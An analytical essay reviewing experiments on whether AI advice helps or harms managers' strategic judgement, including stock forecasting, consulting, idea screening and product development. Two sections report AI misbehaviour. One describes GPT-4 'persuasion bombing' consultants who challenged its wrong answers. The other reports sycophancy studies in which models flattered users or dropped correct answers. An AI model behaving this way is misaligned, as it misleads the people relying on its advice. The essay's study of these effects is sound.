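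## Does AI advice make managers' strategic judgements worse?

The effect of AI advice on managers' judgement depends on the task. In a 2023 experiment, consultants who had GPT-4 did much better at developing a new product than those without it, but were wrong more often on a business problem that the researchers had chosen to mislead the model. Executives who asked ChatGPT about a share price became more optimistic and less accurate in their forecasts. Two other experiments with managers found modest gains or no clear change in the quality of their judgement, although the AI changed how they reasoned and sometimes how confident they felt.

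### The Nvidia experiment

*Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) explains the design. Each participant saw a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the chip company, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

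The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, and the people who talked to each other lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' proved more accurate. Çelebi gives the direction of these changes in accuracy but not their size.

The difference in optimism is good evidence because executives were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or join a discussion group. The difference in accuracy is much weaker evidence because it depends on Nvidia's later share price. For example, if the average first forecast in both groups was $140 and the price ended at $130, the error of the average forecast would rise from $10 to $15.11 among ChatGPT users and fall to $7.80 in the discussion groups. If the price ended at $155, the same revisions would reduce the ChatGPT users' error from $15 to $9.89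 and raise the other group's to $17.20. The executives would have behaved identically in both cases, but in the second, ChatGPT would have appeared to improve their forecasts.

The 300 participants do not solve this problem. If they all took part at about the same time, they made 300 forecasts of one outcome. If the sessions were spread over several months, they forecast a few outcomes, all from one unusually volatile company.

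The experiment also had no group that reconsidered alone, without ChatGPT or discussion. Some of the $5.11 might have appeared without ChatGPT, since people often revise a number when asked for it twice. Discussion is also a form of advice, so the $7.31 gap between the groups combines the effects of ChatGPT and the colleagues. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend using AI together with discussion, which sounds sensible, but no group in the experiment tried it.

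The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, while people in the discussion groups became less likely to. The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence. I'm not convinced by this measure, because an executive who copies $142.37 from a chatbot's answer may have very little confidence in it. Asking the executives for a range they were 80% sure would contain the price would have measured their confidence more directly.

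Finally, the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. A current tool that searches the news might give different advice, though not necessarily more cautious, since news about a rising share tends to be good.

### Do language models expect trends to continue?

Çelebi lists several possible reasons for the result, including that detailed answers seem authoritative and that there are no colleagues to temper extreme views. Another, extrapolation (the tendency to expect recent trends to continue), has the most independent evidence.

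*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with people who had entered more than 1,200 weekly contests on a forecasting website. In each contest, people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the following week. The researchers gave GPT-4o the previous 12 weeks of returns, without the companies' names, and asked it to do the same.

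Both the people and GPT-4o favoured shares that had recently risen, and gave the latest week the most weight. Over periods this short, shares that have just risen tend to fall back slightly, so the shares GPT-4o ranked higher tended to do worse afterwards. GPT-4o gave more weight to recent gains than to recent losses, while people did the opposite. If ChatGPT treated Nvidia's long rise in the same way, that could explain why the experiment found it more optimistic than the executives' colleagues.

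GPT-4o was also too optimistic on average. For 10,000 randomly chosen pairs of a share and a month, it predicted an average return of 2.2% for the next month, when the true average was 1.15%. Compounded over a year, these returns come to about 30% and 15%.

GPT-4o was much better at judging uncertainty. When Chen and colleagues asked it for a range that should contain the next month's return 80% of the time, the range did so 76.9% of the time. In an earlier survey of finance chiefs, the equivalent figure was 36%, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green. The comparison is rough because the finance chiefs were forecasting the whole market and GPT-4o was forecasting individual shares. A range based on each share's past returns would have done slightly better than GPT-4o, containing the next month's return 79.0% of the time. But an executive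 who asked a chatbot for a range might become less overconfident, even if the chatbot's central forecast was too high.

The later version of the research, summarised by Markus' Academy, covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as well as GPT-4o. It finds that extrapolation is largely common to all three. The bias persisted with simulated returns, so it did not come only from memorised data about particular shares. The models could also explain the bias when asked. Telling them to avoid it, or to use a statistical model, removed at most a third of the effect. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts of monthly returns.

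Extrapolation is therefore a plausible explanation, but the Nvidia experiment did not test it. Participants discussed a famous company with ChatGPT, which may have drawn on years of enthusiastic articles about Nvidia rather than on the shape of the chart. Repeating the experiment with a share whose price had been falling would help to separate these explanations. If ChatGPT extrapolates, discussing that share with it should lead participants to lower their forecasts.

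Other results from 2026 are more favourable to AI forecasts. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity and found recurring errors, including financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information, but the models' recommendations could outperform the market with suitable guidance and supervision. Share prices are also especially hard to predict because they already reflect most of what is publicly known about a company.

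AI made better predictions about technology ventures than people did in a tournament described in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, and adding a person made the AI's predictions worse. The strategy researcher Felipe Csaszar attributes the AI's success partly to the limits on what any person can read and remember. If this result holds for a company's own decisions, a manager who gives the AI's forecast more weight will usually do better, and colleagues who talk her out of it may do harm. Most readers would take the opposite lesson from the Nvidia experiment.

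Only outcomes can show whether a forecast was good, so agreement with experts would not settle which lesson is right. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models' ratings of startup pitches had a 52% correlation with venture capitalists' ratings, and points out that both sets of ratings could be wrong.

### Is it a mistake to trust AI more than people?

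In *Managerial Overreliance on AI-Augmented Decision-Making Processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. The executives trusted advice from an AI system more than advice from people. This is one of the few experiments on people at the top of companies, but it is also limited by the lack of an outcome.

The title calls this over-reliance, but the experiment can't show that anyone made a mistake, because the project was hypothetical and had no outcome to judge the executives' choices against. Trusting the AI more would be a bias if the executives had no reason to think it was the better adviser, but they may have assumed that it had analysed more data than a person could. For some forecasts, such as those in the Michigan tournament, they would have been right to prefer it.

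Researchers could settle the matter by varying the quality of the advice as well as its source. If executives followed bad advice more often when it was attributed to an AI, but followed good advice no more often, the attribution would make their decisions worse. If they followed both more often, the effect would depend on how often the AI was right and how serious each kind of error was.

Still, the result gives little support to the idea that senior people are naturally suspicious of AI. It also differs from Kahn and colleagues' finding that military cadets responded about equally to advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst. But the cadets were identifying aircraft, and executives may think AI has more of an advantage in analysing investments.

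### The consulting experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy. Unlike the executives' scenario, the experiment included a problem with a right answer. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and short training materials on how to use it well.

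About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected group of customers, which involved proposing ideas, choosing one and planning its launch. Graders rated the work of those with GPT-4 about 40% higher in quality than the work of those without it. Consultants who had scored below average on an earlier task gained the most. These consultants were developing their own ideas. Other experiments have tested the separate skill of screening other people's ideas.

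The other half had to say which of a company's three brands had the most potential for growth. They had notes from interviews with people at the company and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete but pointed to the wrong brand unless it was read alongside details in the interviews. The researchers chose the problem because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong when consultants used the model in the obvious way.

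| Consultants working on the brand problem | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70% |
| With GPT-4 and training | 60% |

The two GPT-4 groups averaged about 65%, roughly 20 percentage points below the score without AI. People often quote the relative drop, which is 23%. This can also be read as GPT-4 leading about one in four consultants who would have solved the problem alone to choose the wrong brand.

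This is strong evidence that AI can lead professionals into errors they would otherwise have avoided. Unlike Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the task resembled the consultants' everyday work, and most of them could do it. But the 23% does not measure how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers looked for a problem on which it would. To judge whether GPT-4 was worth having, a firm would need to know how many of its real assignments resembled the brand problem and how many resembled the shoe problem.

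It would also need to recognise them in advance, which is harder, because choosing a brand doesn't look more difficult for a computer than inventing a shoe. Graders also rated the AI users' written recommendations on the brand problem more highly, even when the recommendations were wrong. A partner reviewing the work might therefore have found a wrong memo more persuasive than a right one.

The trained group did worse than the group given GPT-4 without training, perhaps because learning to use the tool made people more confident in it. But with about 120 consultants in each group, a gap of ten percentage points would arise by chance about one time in ten, so I wouldn't conclude that training makes things worse. The result does suggest that training people to use a model more effectively isn't enough to teach them when to doubt it.

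GPT-4 is now an old model, and current models might well solve the brand problem. But they will have other weaknesses, which users will have to discover.

### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

Some of the consultants did doubt GPT-4. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 244 consultants' conversations with GPT-4 about the brand problem. A little over 70 of the consultants tried to validate the model's answers, and that number is sometimes mistakenly given as the size of the study. About seven in ten did not question GPT-4 in the conversation, although some may have checked its answer against the spreadsheet without saying so.

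The consultants who questioned GPT-4's output checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or said that they disagreed. GPT-4 often responded with a more forceful defence of its recommendation, adding analysis, supporting detail and reassurance. A consultant who had raised one doubt then had several new claims to assess. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

A model is sometimes right to defend its answer. If a manager challenges a correct forecast because she dislikes it, a good adviser should explain why it still holds, and a model that dropped every answer at the first objection would be useless. In this case, however, GPT-4 was often defending the wrong brand. The conversations also came from a problem chosen to produce errors, so they don't show how GPT-4 would have responded to challenges when it was right. To judge whether its persistence was harmful, we would need to compare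 its responses to good and bad objections, because a useful model would give way much more often to the good ones.

The consultants who challenged GPT-4 were not a random group, so comparing their results with everyone else's would not tell us whether challenging it helped or hurt. They may have been more careful than the others, or may have received worse answers.

#### The opposite problem

Many users will be more familiar with the reverse behaviour, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of accuracy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases. In about 44% of all cases the change was from wrong to right, and in about 15% it was from right to wrong.

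The 58% sycophancy figure includes both kinds of change, which makes the problem look worse than it is. A model that corrects itself after a valid objection is helping its user. The 15% is more worrying, because in those cases the user persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer.

Models also tend to approve of what their users have done. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. Many of the questions were about personal conflicts, so the 50% figure can't be applied to business plans, but a model could similarly approve of a launch that an executive describes as her own idea.

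Questioning a model can also improve its answers, as follow-up questions did in Okumura's and Zyskind's experiments. These questions didn't tell the model what answer the user wanted, which may be why they worked better than the consultants' objections, though the models and tasks also differed.

A manager can't learn much from whether a model keeps its answer when challenged, because GPT-4 could keep a wrong answer and later models sometimes changed correct ones. She learns more if the reply points her to something she can look up, such as a line in an interview that contradicts the spreadsheet.

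### A system built for strategy

General chatbots are not designed to improve strategic thinking, so a system built for that purpose might do better. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes one called Aristotle, which guides managers through setting out a "theory of value", an explanation of why a business should succeed. One such theory might be that better demand forecasts would reduce over-ordering, which would cut waste and raise profits.

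In December 2024, the researchers tested a reduced version of Aristotle on 976 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager wrote a plan for a profitable technology company that would halve food waste in restaurants within five years, estimated the plan's chance of success, and rated their confidence in it from one to seven. Each then revised the plan alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with the reduced Aristotle. The reduced Aristotle used three GPT-4o assistants. One proposed theories, one explained them, and the third passed each question to one of the other two. Two experts rated every plan before and after revision, without knowing who had used AI.

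| Change compared with people who revised alone | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |

GPT-4o made the plans slightly better, and the managers' own estimates rose by less than the experts' did, which does not suggest overconfidence. Aristotle made managers more hopeful about their plans, though experts judged that the plans had not improved on average. A company that asked its managers whether the tool had helped would probably have preferred Aristotle.

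People who revised alone also became more optimistic, raising their estimates by about 5.2 percentage points. The total rise with GPT-4o was about 6.9 points, so three-quarters of it would have happened anyway. Without this comparison, which the Nvidia experiment lacked, the researchers might have blamed GPT-4o for optimism that comes from spending more time on one's own plan.

#### Did experience help?

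The paper's main claim is that experienced managers benefited from Aristotle "without confidence inflation", but its own results show that their confidence increased. Among the 184 participants with at least ten years of managerial experience, Aristotle raised the experts' quality rating by 0.42 points. These managers' confidence rose by 0.39 points, more than the average for all participants, and their estimates of success rose by about four percentage points. Their agreement with survey statements about relying on AI did not clearly rise. The greater confidence may be reasonable, since their plans were also rated higher.

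The gain in quality is uncertain. It comes from about 60 people in each condition, and the researchers looked at several outcomes in several groups. A p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, will turn up fairly often by chance in such an analysis. If the gain is real, the less experienced managers must have done slightly worse with Aristotle than alone, by about 0.14 points, because the average effect across all participants was close to zero.

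By contrast, among the 113 participants with doctorates, those who used Aristotle raised their estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points more than those who worked alone, with no clear improvement in quality. The messages they sent may explain why. Of these Aristotle users, 64% asked only one question, compared with 34% of those who used GPT-4o, and they more often handed over the whole task. Experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine what they had written. These groups are again small, and participants chose how to use the system.

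Both AI tools also made participants more favourable towards relying on AI, according to the survey questions the paper uses to measure automation bias. But participants who scored higher on these questions at the start improved their plans slightly more, if anything. A favourable attitude to AI is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance, at least on a task where the AI's help was often good.

The experiment also has more general limits. Participants came from Prolific and had an average of four years of managerial experience. The researchers deliberately used a simple version of Aristotle and a simple problem, to make it hard for the system to succeed. The experts' ratings are opinions about plans that nobody carried out. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record experiments before publishing the results, lists a trial of Aristotle on company acquisitions. That trial would be a considerably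 better test because it will judge managers' decisions partly by how well they match real outcomes.

### Advice under time pressure

Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, compared people's judgements with a real outcome. They showed 348 people pitch videos for two products on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. A water bottle with a built-in filter met its funding goal, reached its backers and went on sale elsewhere, while a charging and storage device for power sockets did none of these. Participants listed the pros and cons of each product and said which would be more successful.

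All participants said they had held a job with responsibility for business strategy, and about 70% described themselves as managers or top-level employees. Some had three minutes to watch and evaluate each pitch, and the others had as long as they wanted. Some participants also had a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It had a transcript of each video, and the researchers had told it to use only what the videos contained. Participants mostly asked it for pros and cons or for facts such as the price, so what it did was close to summarising.

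| Chose the successful product | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62.1% of 87 people | 65.9% of 85 people |
| Three minutes per pitch | 54.3% of 105 people | 64.8% of 71 people |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The figures don't show any harm to accuracy, although the paper calls its findings a cautionary case for using language models in strategy. Across both rows, 65.4% of people with the chatbot chose correctly, compared with 57.8% without it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 3 points worse to 18 points better, so a useful improvement is quite possible and a large loss of accuracy is unlikely.

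Two features of the design make even that conclusion shaky. Everyone judged the same pair of products, so, as with Nvidia, the result depends heavily on one case. If the socket device had succeeded and the bottle had failed, the same answers would have made the chatbot look harmful. The researchers also excluded 62 people, including 13 who had the chatbot but did not use it. That left 71 people with both the chatbot and the time limit, compared with 105 with the time limit alone. If the excluded people were the ones who struggled most, the rest would look better than the full group.

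The chatbot had much clearer effects on how people analysed the products. Kanis and colleagues sorted each person's pros and cons into ten categories, such as costs, market size and value to the customer, and counted the categories used for each product, for a maximum of 20. With no time limit, people covered an average of 4.1 categories alone and 9.4 with the chatbot. Under the time limit, the average rose only from 3.2 to 4.2. The chatbot also drew attention to matters beyond the customer's point of view, such as costs and how easily a rival could copy the product. With no time limit, these made up 42% of the points people listed with the chatbot and 17% of those they listed alone.

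The broader analysis did not produce a clear gain here, although one would expect it to help a manager avoid missing something important, as the executive with the market report did. One obvious point about the bottle may have mattered more than ten minor ones, or people may have copied points into their lists without thinking about them. The second explanation fits some of the other results. People with the chatbot reported more information overload, felt less ownership of the analysis, and remembered fewer of the points they had written.

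The chatbot did not reduce time pressure either. Among people given three minutes per pitch, those with the chatbot felt more rushed than those without it (average ratings of 5.6 and 4.3). They had to watch the video, question the chatbot, read its replies and write their lists in the same three minutes. An executive who opens a chatbot shortly before a meeting may be similarly rushed if she asks it further questions rather than just getting a one-page summary. She would arrive with more considerations, but might find it harder to explain to her colleagues why any of them should decide the matter.

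## What happens when AI helps choose which products to pursue?

AI can give a company better product ideas to choose from, and an AI recommendation without reasons can help people screen them. In a field experiment on screening, people who also saw written reasons followed the AI's advice slightly more often but chose no better than people who saw only the recommendation. They also turned down more ideas that experts rated highly. Neither that experiment nor a large one on generating ideas tracked any product to market.

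A product decision usually passes through four stages, and AI output can introduce a different error at each.

| Stage | What AI may produce | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering customer evidence | Summaries of interviews, or answers from simulated customers | The team misses a real need or believes in a false one |
| Generating ideas | Lists of possible products | The ideas are competent but alike |
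| Screening ideas | A recommendation to pass or reject, perhaps with reasons | The team rejects a good idea or passes a weak one |
| Committing money | Forecasts and business cases | The team expects too much of the idea that looks best |

### Gathering customer evidence

Suppose a company interviews 30 customers about a scheduling app. Most ask for a better calendar, but three work in hospitals and can't use the app because it stores patients' names abroad. An AI summary that ranks points by how often customers mention them will put the calendar first and may omit the hospitals' problem, even if hospitals are the company's largest potential market. The summary may also drop customers' doubts, for instance by shortening "I'd probably use it" to "would use it".

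A human analyst can make the same mistakes, especially after reading twenty interviews. To compare AI and a human analyst fairly, a company would have both analyse the same interviews, then record which needs each one missed and whether those omissions would have changed what the team built. Measuring how often they agree isn't enough, because they could agree about 27 customers and differ on the three from hospitals.

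Instead of interviewing customers, some companies ask a language model to answer as a customer would. *El origen de los malos resultados con IA*, an article in the Argentine newspaper *La Nación*, summarizes a working paper by researchers at Harvard, Wharton, Northwestern and Columbia and describes two problems with this. One is that a model may treat a higher price as a sign of a better product, whereas a proper pricing test changes only the price.

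A company could set the wrong price if its simulated customers treat a higher price as a sign of quality. Suppose 40 of every 100 real customers would buy a digital product at $20, and 28 would buy it at $25. Raising the price would cut revenue from $800 to $700. But if 36 of every 100 simulated customers buy at $25, the company will expect revenue to rise to $900.

The other problem is that digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, choose rationally much more often than real people do. They may therefore be a poor guide to products that depend on habit or inattention, such as a subscription that customers forget to cancel. La Nación gives no figures for either error and describes no product decision that went wrong because of one.

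### Generating ideas

There is better evidence that AI helps people generate ideas. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a 2024 experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer goods company. In a one-day online workshop, they developed proposals for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

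| Quality of proposals, compared with one person without AI | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | baseline | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Pair | +0.24 | +0.39 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 means the average person with AI did better than about 64% of people working alone without it. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Pairs with AI were not significantly better than pairs without it, although the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain as large as the one for individuals.

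AI also made the proposals more balanced. Without it, researchers tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones, but with it both groups wrote proposals that combined the two.

More than three raters, on average, scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The raters were business and engineering students trained in P&G's criteria, though the paper calls them experts. Proposals written with AI were much longer, which may have impressed the raters. The people who used AI had also received an hour's training in prompting it. The paper reports that the best ideas were good enough to enter P&G's development process, but it has no data on sales, so it can't show that AI led to better products.

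The researchers also concluded that the improvement came mainly from AI producing better ideas to start with, and that AI did not make people better at choosing among them. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment where teams spent about 15 minutes searching for ideas and then about 15 minutes selecting one. Human judges rated the results as more creative when teams had AI during the search than when they had it only during selection or not at all, and ratings from a panel of AI judges showed a similar advantage. Creativity is only one reason to choose a product, though, so AI could still help a team select ideas that are more profitable or easier to build.

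Even when AI improves individual ideas, it can make a company's ideas less varied. La Nación explains that a model trained to predict likely words tends towards typical answers, and that people who read a typical answer find it harder to think of unusual ones. Companies that use similar models may then end up with similar products. The P&G results don't rule out this loss of variety, because the raters scored each proposal separately, so many proposals for the same product could all have scored well.

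### Screening ideas at MIT Solve

When ideas become easier to generate, screening becomes harder because there are more of them to read. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures, received more than 2,200 applications for its 2024 competitions. Its staff normally reject about half of applications at the first stage. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could help with this stage.

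They randomly chose 48 of the 531 applications to a competition on access to healthcare. The 228 screeners consisted of 72 MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, and 156 students or recent graduates. Each screened between 10 and 30 applications, with a countdown of two and a half minutes for each, and worked under two of three conditions:

- no AI recommendation
- a recommendation to pass or fail the application on each of five criteria
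- the same recommendations with written reasons

Three of the criteria were matters of fact, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype. The other two required subjective judgements about whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The researchers gave GPT-4 examples of MIT Solve's decisions from the previous year and set the passing threshold to match the programme's aim of rejecting more than half of applications. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48.

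Across 3,002 decisions, screeners moved towards the AI's recommendations when they could see them.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when it recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when it recommended rejecting | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Passed the application | 68% | 62% | 57% |

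Screeners who saw no recommendation agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time, not much more than the 47% or so expected by chance, given how often they and GPT-4 passed applications. GPT-4's choices about which applications should advance were therefore quite different from the screeners' own.

#### Is it 19% or 19 percentage points?

The abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes screeners with AI as "19% more likely" to agree with it. The data instead support the 19 percentage points given in the abstract of the 2025 working paper of the same title. Agreement rose from 54% to 73% when screeners saw only the AI's recommendation, a relative increase of about 35%. It rose by 21 points when they also saw written reasons.

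#### Were people more willing to follow advice to reject?

Agreement rose by 22 to 27 percentage points when the AI recommended rejecting an application and by 10 points when it recommended passing it. However, screeners already agreed with most of the recommendations to pass, so there was less room for an increase.

These estimates assume that seeing the AI's recommendation never moved anyone away from it. When the AI recommended passing an application, people would have rejected it 22% of the time on their own, and the recommendation changed about 45% of those decisions (10 ÷ 22). When the AI recommended rejection, people would have passed the application 62% of the time, and the recommendation changed about 35% of those decisions without reasons and 44% with them. By this measure, people were no more willing to follow advice to reject than advice to pass. The AI changed more decisions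 towards rejection because it recommended rejecting so many applications that people would have passed.

#### What did the written reasons add?

The AI's reasons made a difference mainly when screeners could not check its judgment against the application. When the AI rejected an application on a matter of opinion, such as whether the idea deserved a reviewer's time, 24% of decisions made without AI agreed with it, compared with 44% when screeners saw only its recommendation and 56% when they also saw its reasons. When it rejected an application on a matter of fact, such as whether there was evidence of a prototype, agreement was about 80% with or without reasons.

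Lane and colleagues (2025) found that people agreed more with GPT-4's recommendation when its reasons were more persuasive and were consistent across the five criteria. They suggest that people used coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the recommendation was right. Coherence is weak evidence of this, because a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. The reasons also did not show how GPT-4 had reached its verdict; it produced both by predicting text.

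Time pressure may have made this shortcut more tempting. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words of reasons for each criterion, or about 1,000 words per application. Reading the reasons alone, without the application, would have taken about four minutes at an ordinary speed, well over the time available.

Screeners who saw reasons and clicked more on the page were more likely to overrule rejections on matters of fact. Clicking may have helped them find errors, but screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

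The effects were generally similar for the 72 experts and the other screeners, which suggests that knowing the field gave little protection. The screening website also offered an AI-written summary of each application, apparently in all three conditions, so even the screeners without a recommendation may have relied on AI for part of what they knew about the applications.

### Did AI improve the screening?

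According to both 2025 abstracts, screeners made better choices in the two AI conditions than without AI. Experts had evaluated all the applications in depth, and the researchers checked whether screeners passed those the experts rated highly and rejected those they rated poorly. The improvement is as important as the finding that screeners followed the AI's advice, because screeners should follow good advice. ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, a podcast with the co-author Charles Ayoubi, describes the result the same way.

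Written reasons did less well in other versions of the research. In the 2024 version, people who saw only the recommendation chose better than either people who also saw reasons or people who had no AI. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which the bare recommendation improved decisions but the recommendation with reasons did not. In every version, a bare recommendation helped and adding reasons did not help further. The versions differ on whether people given reasons still did better than people with no AI, so any such advantage may depend on how the researchers measured quality.

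The measure is open to question. The newest version compares screeners' decisions with those of four experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the technology consultancy Okoone. Four experts who read an application carefully should judge it better than one person with two and a half minutes, but they can't know which ventures will succeed. If GPT-4 and the experts both rate clearly written applications higher, for example, following GPT-4 would bring screeners' decisions closer to the experts' without helping screeners find better ventures.

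Seeing the AI's reasons also changed the kind of mistake screeners made. Okoone reports that screeners who saw reasons passed fewer applications that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed. Ayoubi reports that when the AI wrongly recommended rejecting an application, screeners overruled it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, and 40% of the time if they also saw reasons.

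Those percentages probably come from only a few applications. The AI recommended rejecting 28, and the share of decisions that overruled those rejections fell only from about 40% to 35% when people saw reasons. A drop from 80% to 40% on three or four applications would account for that whole change. The number of wrongly rejected applications could be higher if reasons made people more sceptical of the other rejections, but the sample would still be small.

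If the figures are right, AI recommendations would weaken one of MIT Solve's safeguards. Normally two people screen each application separately and discuss it only if they disagree. Suppose both see the same wrong recommendation to reject a good idea, and each decides independently whether to follow it. If each follows it 20% of the time, both will reject the idea without discussion in 4% of cases. If each follows it 60% of the time, that rises to 36%.

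*The Future of Decision-Making*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute article on the 2024 version, presents the higher rejection rate as a sign of rigour. Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application. Some extra strictness was useful, because unaided screeners passed 68% of applications when the programme wanted to pass about half. But rejecting applications at random would also raise the rejection rate, so whether the screeners were more rigorous depends on which applications they rejected.

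### Why wrongly rejected ideas are hard to detect

A company will find out from sales if it launches a bad product, but it usually won't find out if it rejects a good one, because it never builds that product. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes the failures of screening as "by construction, invisible".

Suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which 20 would succeed. One panel screens them without AI, and another screens the same ideas with AI advice that makes it stricter:

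| | Panel without AI | Panel with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good ideas advanced | 18 | 12 |
| Weak ideas advanced | 42 | 18 |
| Good ideas rejected | 2 | 8 |
| Weak ideas rejected | 38 | 62 |
| Success rate of advanced ideas | 30% | 40% |

The company sees only what happens to the ideas it advances. If it adopts the AI, it will see its success rate rise from 30% to 40% and its failures fall from 42 to 18. Its managers will probably conclude that the AI is working well. They won't see that the company now rejects eight good ideas instead of two.

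The AI may still be worth using. With it, the company misses six good ideas but avoids 24 weak ones, so it is worse off only if a good idea earns more than four times what a weak one wastes. That may often be true in product development, where, as *The Cybernetic Teammate* notes, a handful of top ideas can matter a great deal. The stricter panel would be better in a business where failures are expensive and successes are modest.

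The company could test some of the rejected ideas to estimate its losses, but this is expensive and may not give a clear answer. If it randomly tested 10 of the 70 ideas that the stricter panel rejected, eight of which were good, it would have about a 27% chance of finding no good ones.

Sometimes another company's success shows that rejecting an idea was a mistake. According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers cite Xerox, which ended early projects on Ethernet, a technology for connecting computers, and PostScript, a technology for describing printed pages. Both later became widely used. But such cases come to light only when someone else builds the product, so they are weak evidence of how often companies reject good ideas.

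Unusual ideas may be most at risk of being undervalued. *Innovating with Generative AI* argues that evaluators tend to associate novelty with impracticality, even when they say they value creativity. An AI that learns from a company's past decisions could repeat this bias. GPT-4 received examples of applications that MIT Solve had passed and failed the year before. If the earlier screeners had undervalued unusual ideas, the examples would have encouraged GPT-4 to do the same, and they would not have shown which rejected ventures might have succeeded.

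### Committing money

At the last stage, a company decides which of the surviving ideas to fund, often by comparing forecasts. AI can cause a problem here just by making ideas and forecasts easier to produce. Suppose a company has 10 ideas that would each earn $1 million, and its forecasts are right on average but have unrelated errors with a standard deviation of $200,000. The highest forecast will average about $1.3 million. With 50 ideas, it will average about $1.45 million. The idea with the highest forecast therefore looks better when the company compares more ideas, although none of them would earn more. The same would happen with human forecasts, but people can seldom produce 50 of them.

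Written reasons may do less harm in late-stage decisions than in the first screening. The MIT Solve researchers suggest testing this, Okoone reports, because people deciding on a few projects have more information and stronger incentives to check it. An executive about to spend $10 million on one product has more reason to read the original customer interviews than a screener with two and a half minutes per idea. But she sees only the ideas that passed earlier screening, so her checking can't restore one that an AI recommendation helped remove.

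An idea also needs someone to argue for it. Market Business News' *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* describes an experiment in which 403 employees of the clothing retailer H&M proposed more sustainable uses of shop space. Some used GPT-4o throughout, some started with it and finished alone, and others started alone and then used it. Working alone part of the time made employees feel more ownership of the final idea, particularly if they started alone. Those who felt more ownership were more willing to promote the idea within the company.

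The researchers asked about willingness right after the exercise and did not measure whether anyone promoted an idea or whether H&M adopted it. Stronger ownership could also hurt a company, because employees may defend a weak idea longer if they thought of it themselves. An idea that came mostly from AI may be easier to cancel, which helps if the idea is bad but could leave a good one with nobody to defend it when the budget is tight.

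## When is it right to accept AI advice without checking it?

It is right to accept AI advice without checking it when the drawbacks of checking outweigh the likely benefits. This is often true, because checking takes time and people sometimes replace good advice with something worse. But applying this rule requires knowing roughly how often the AI makes serious errors, and executives seldom know that.

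### The case for accepting advice

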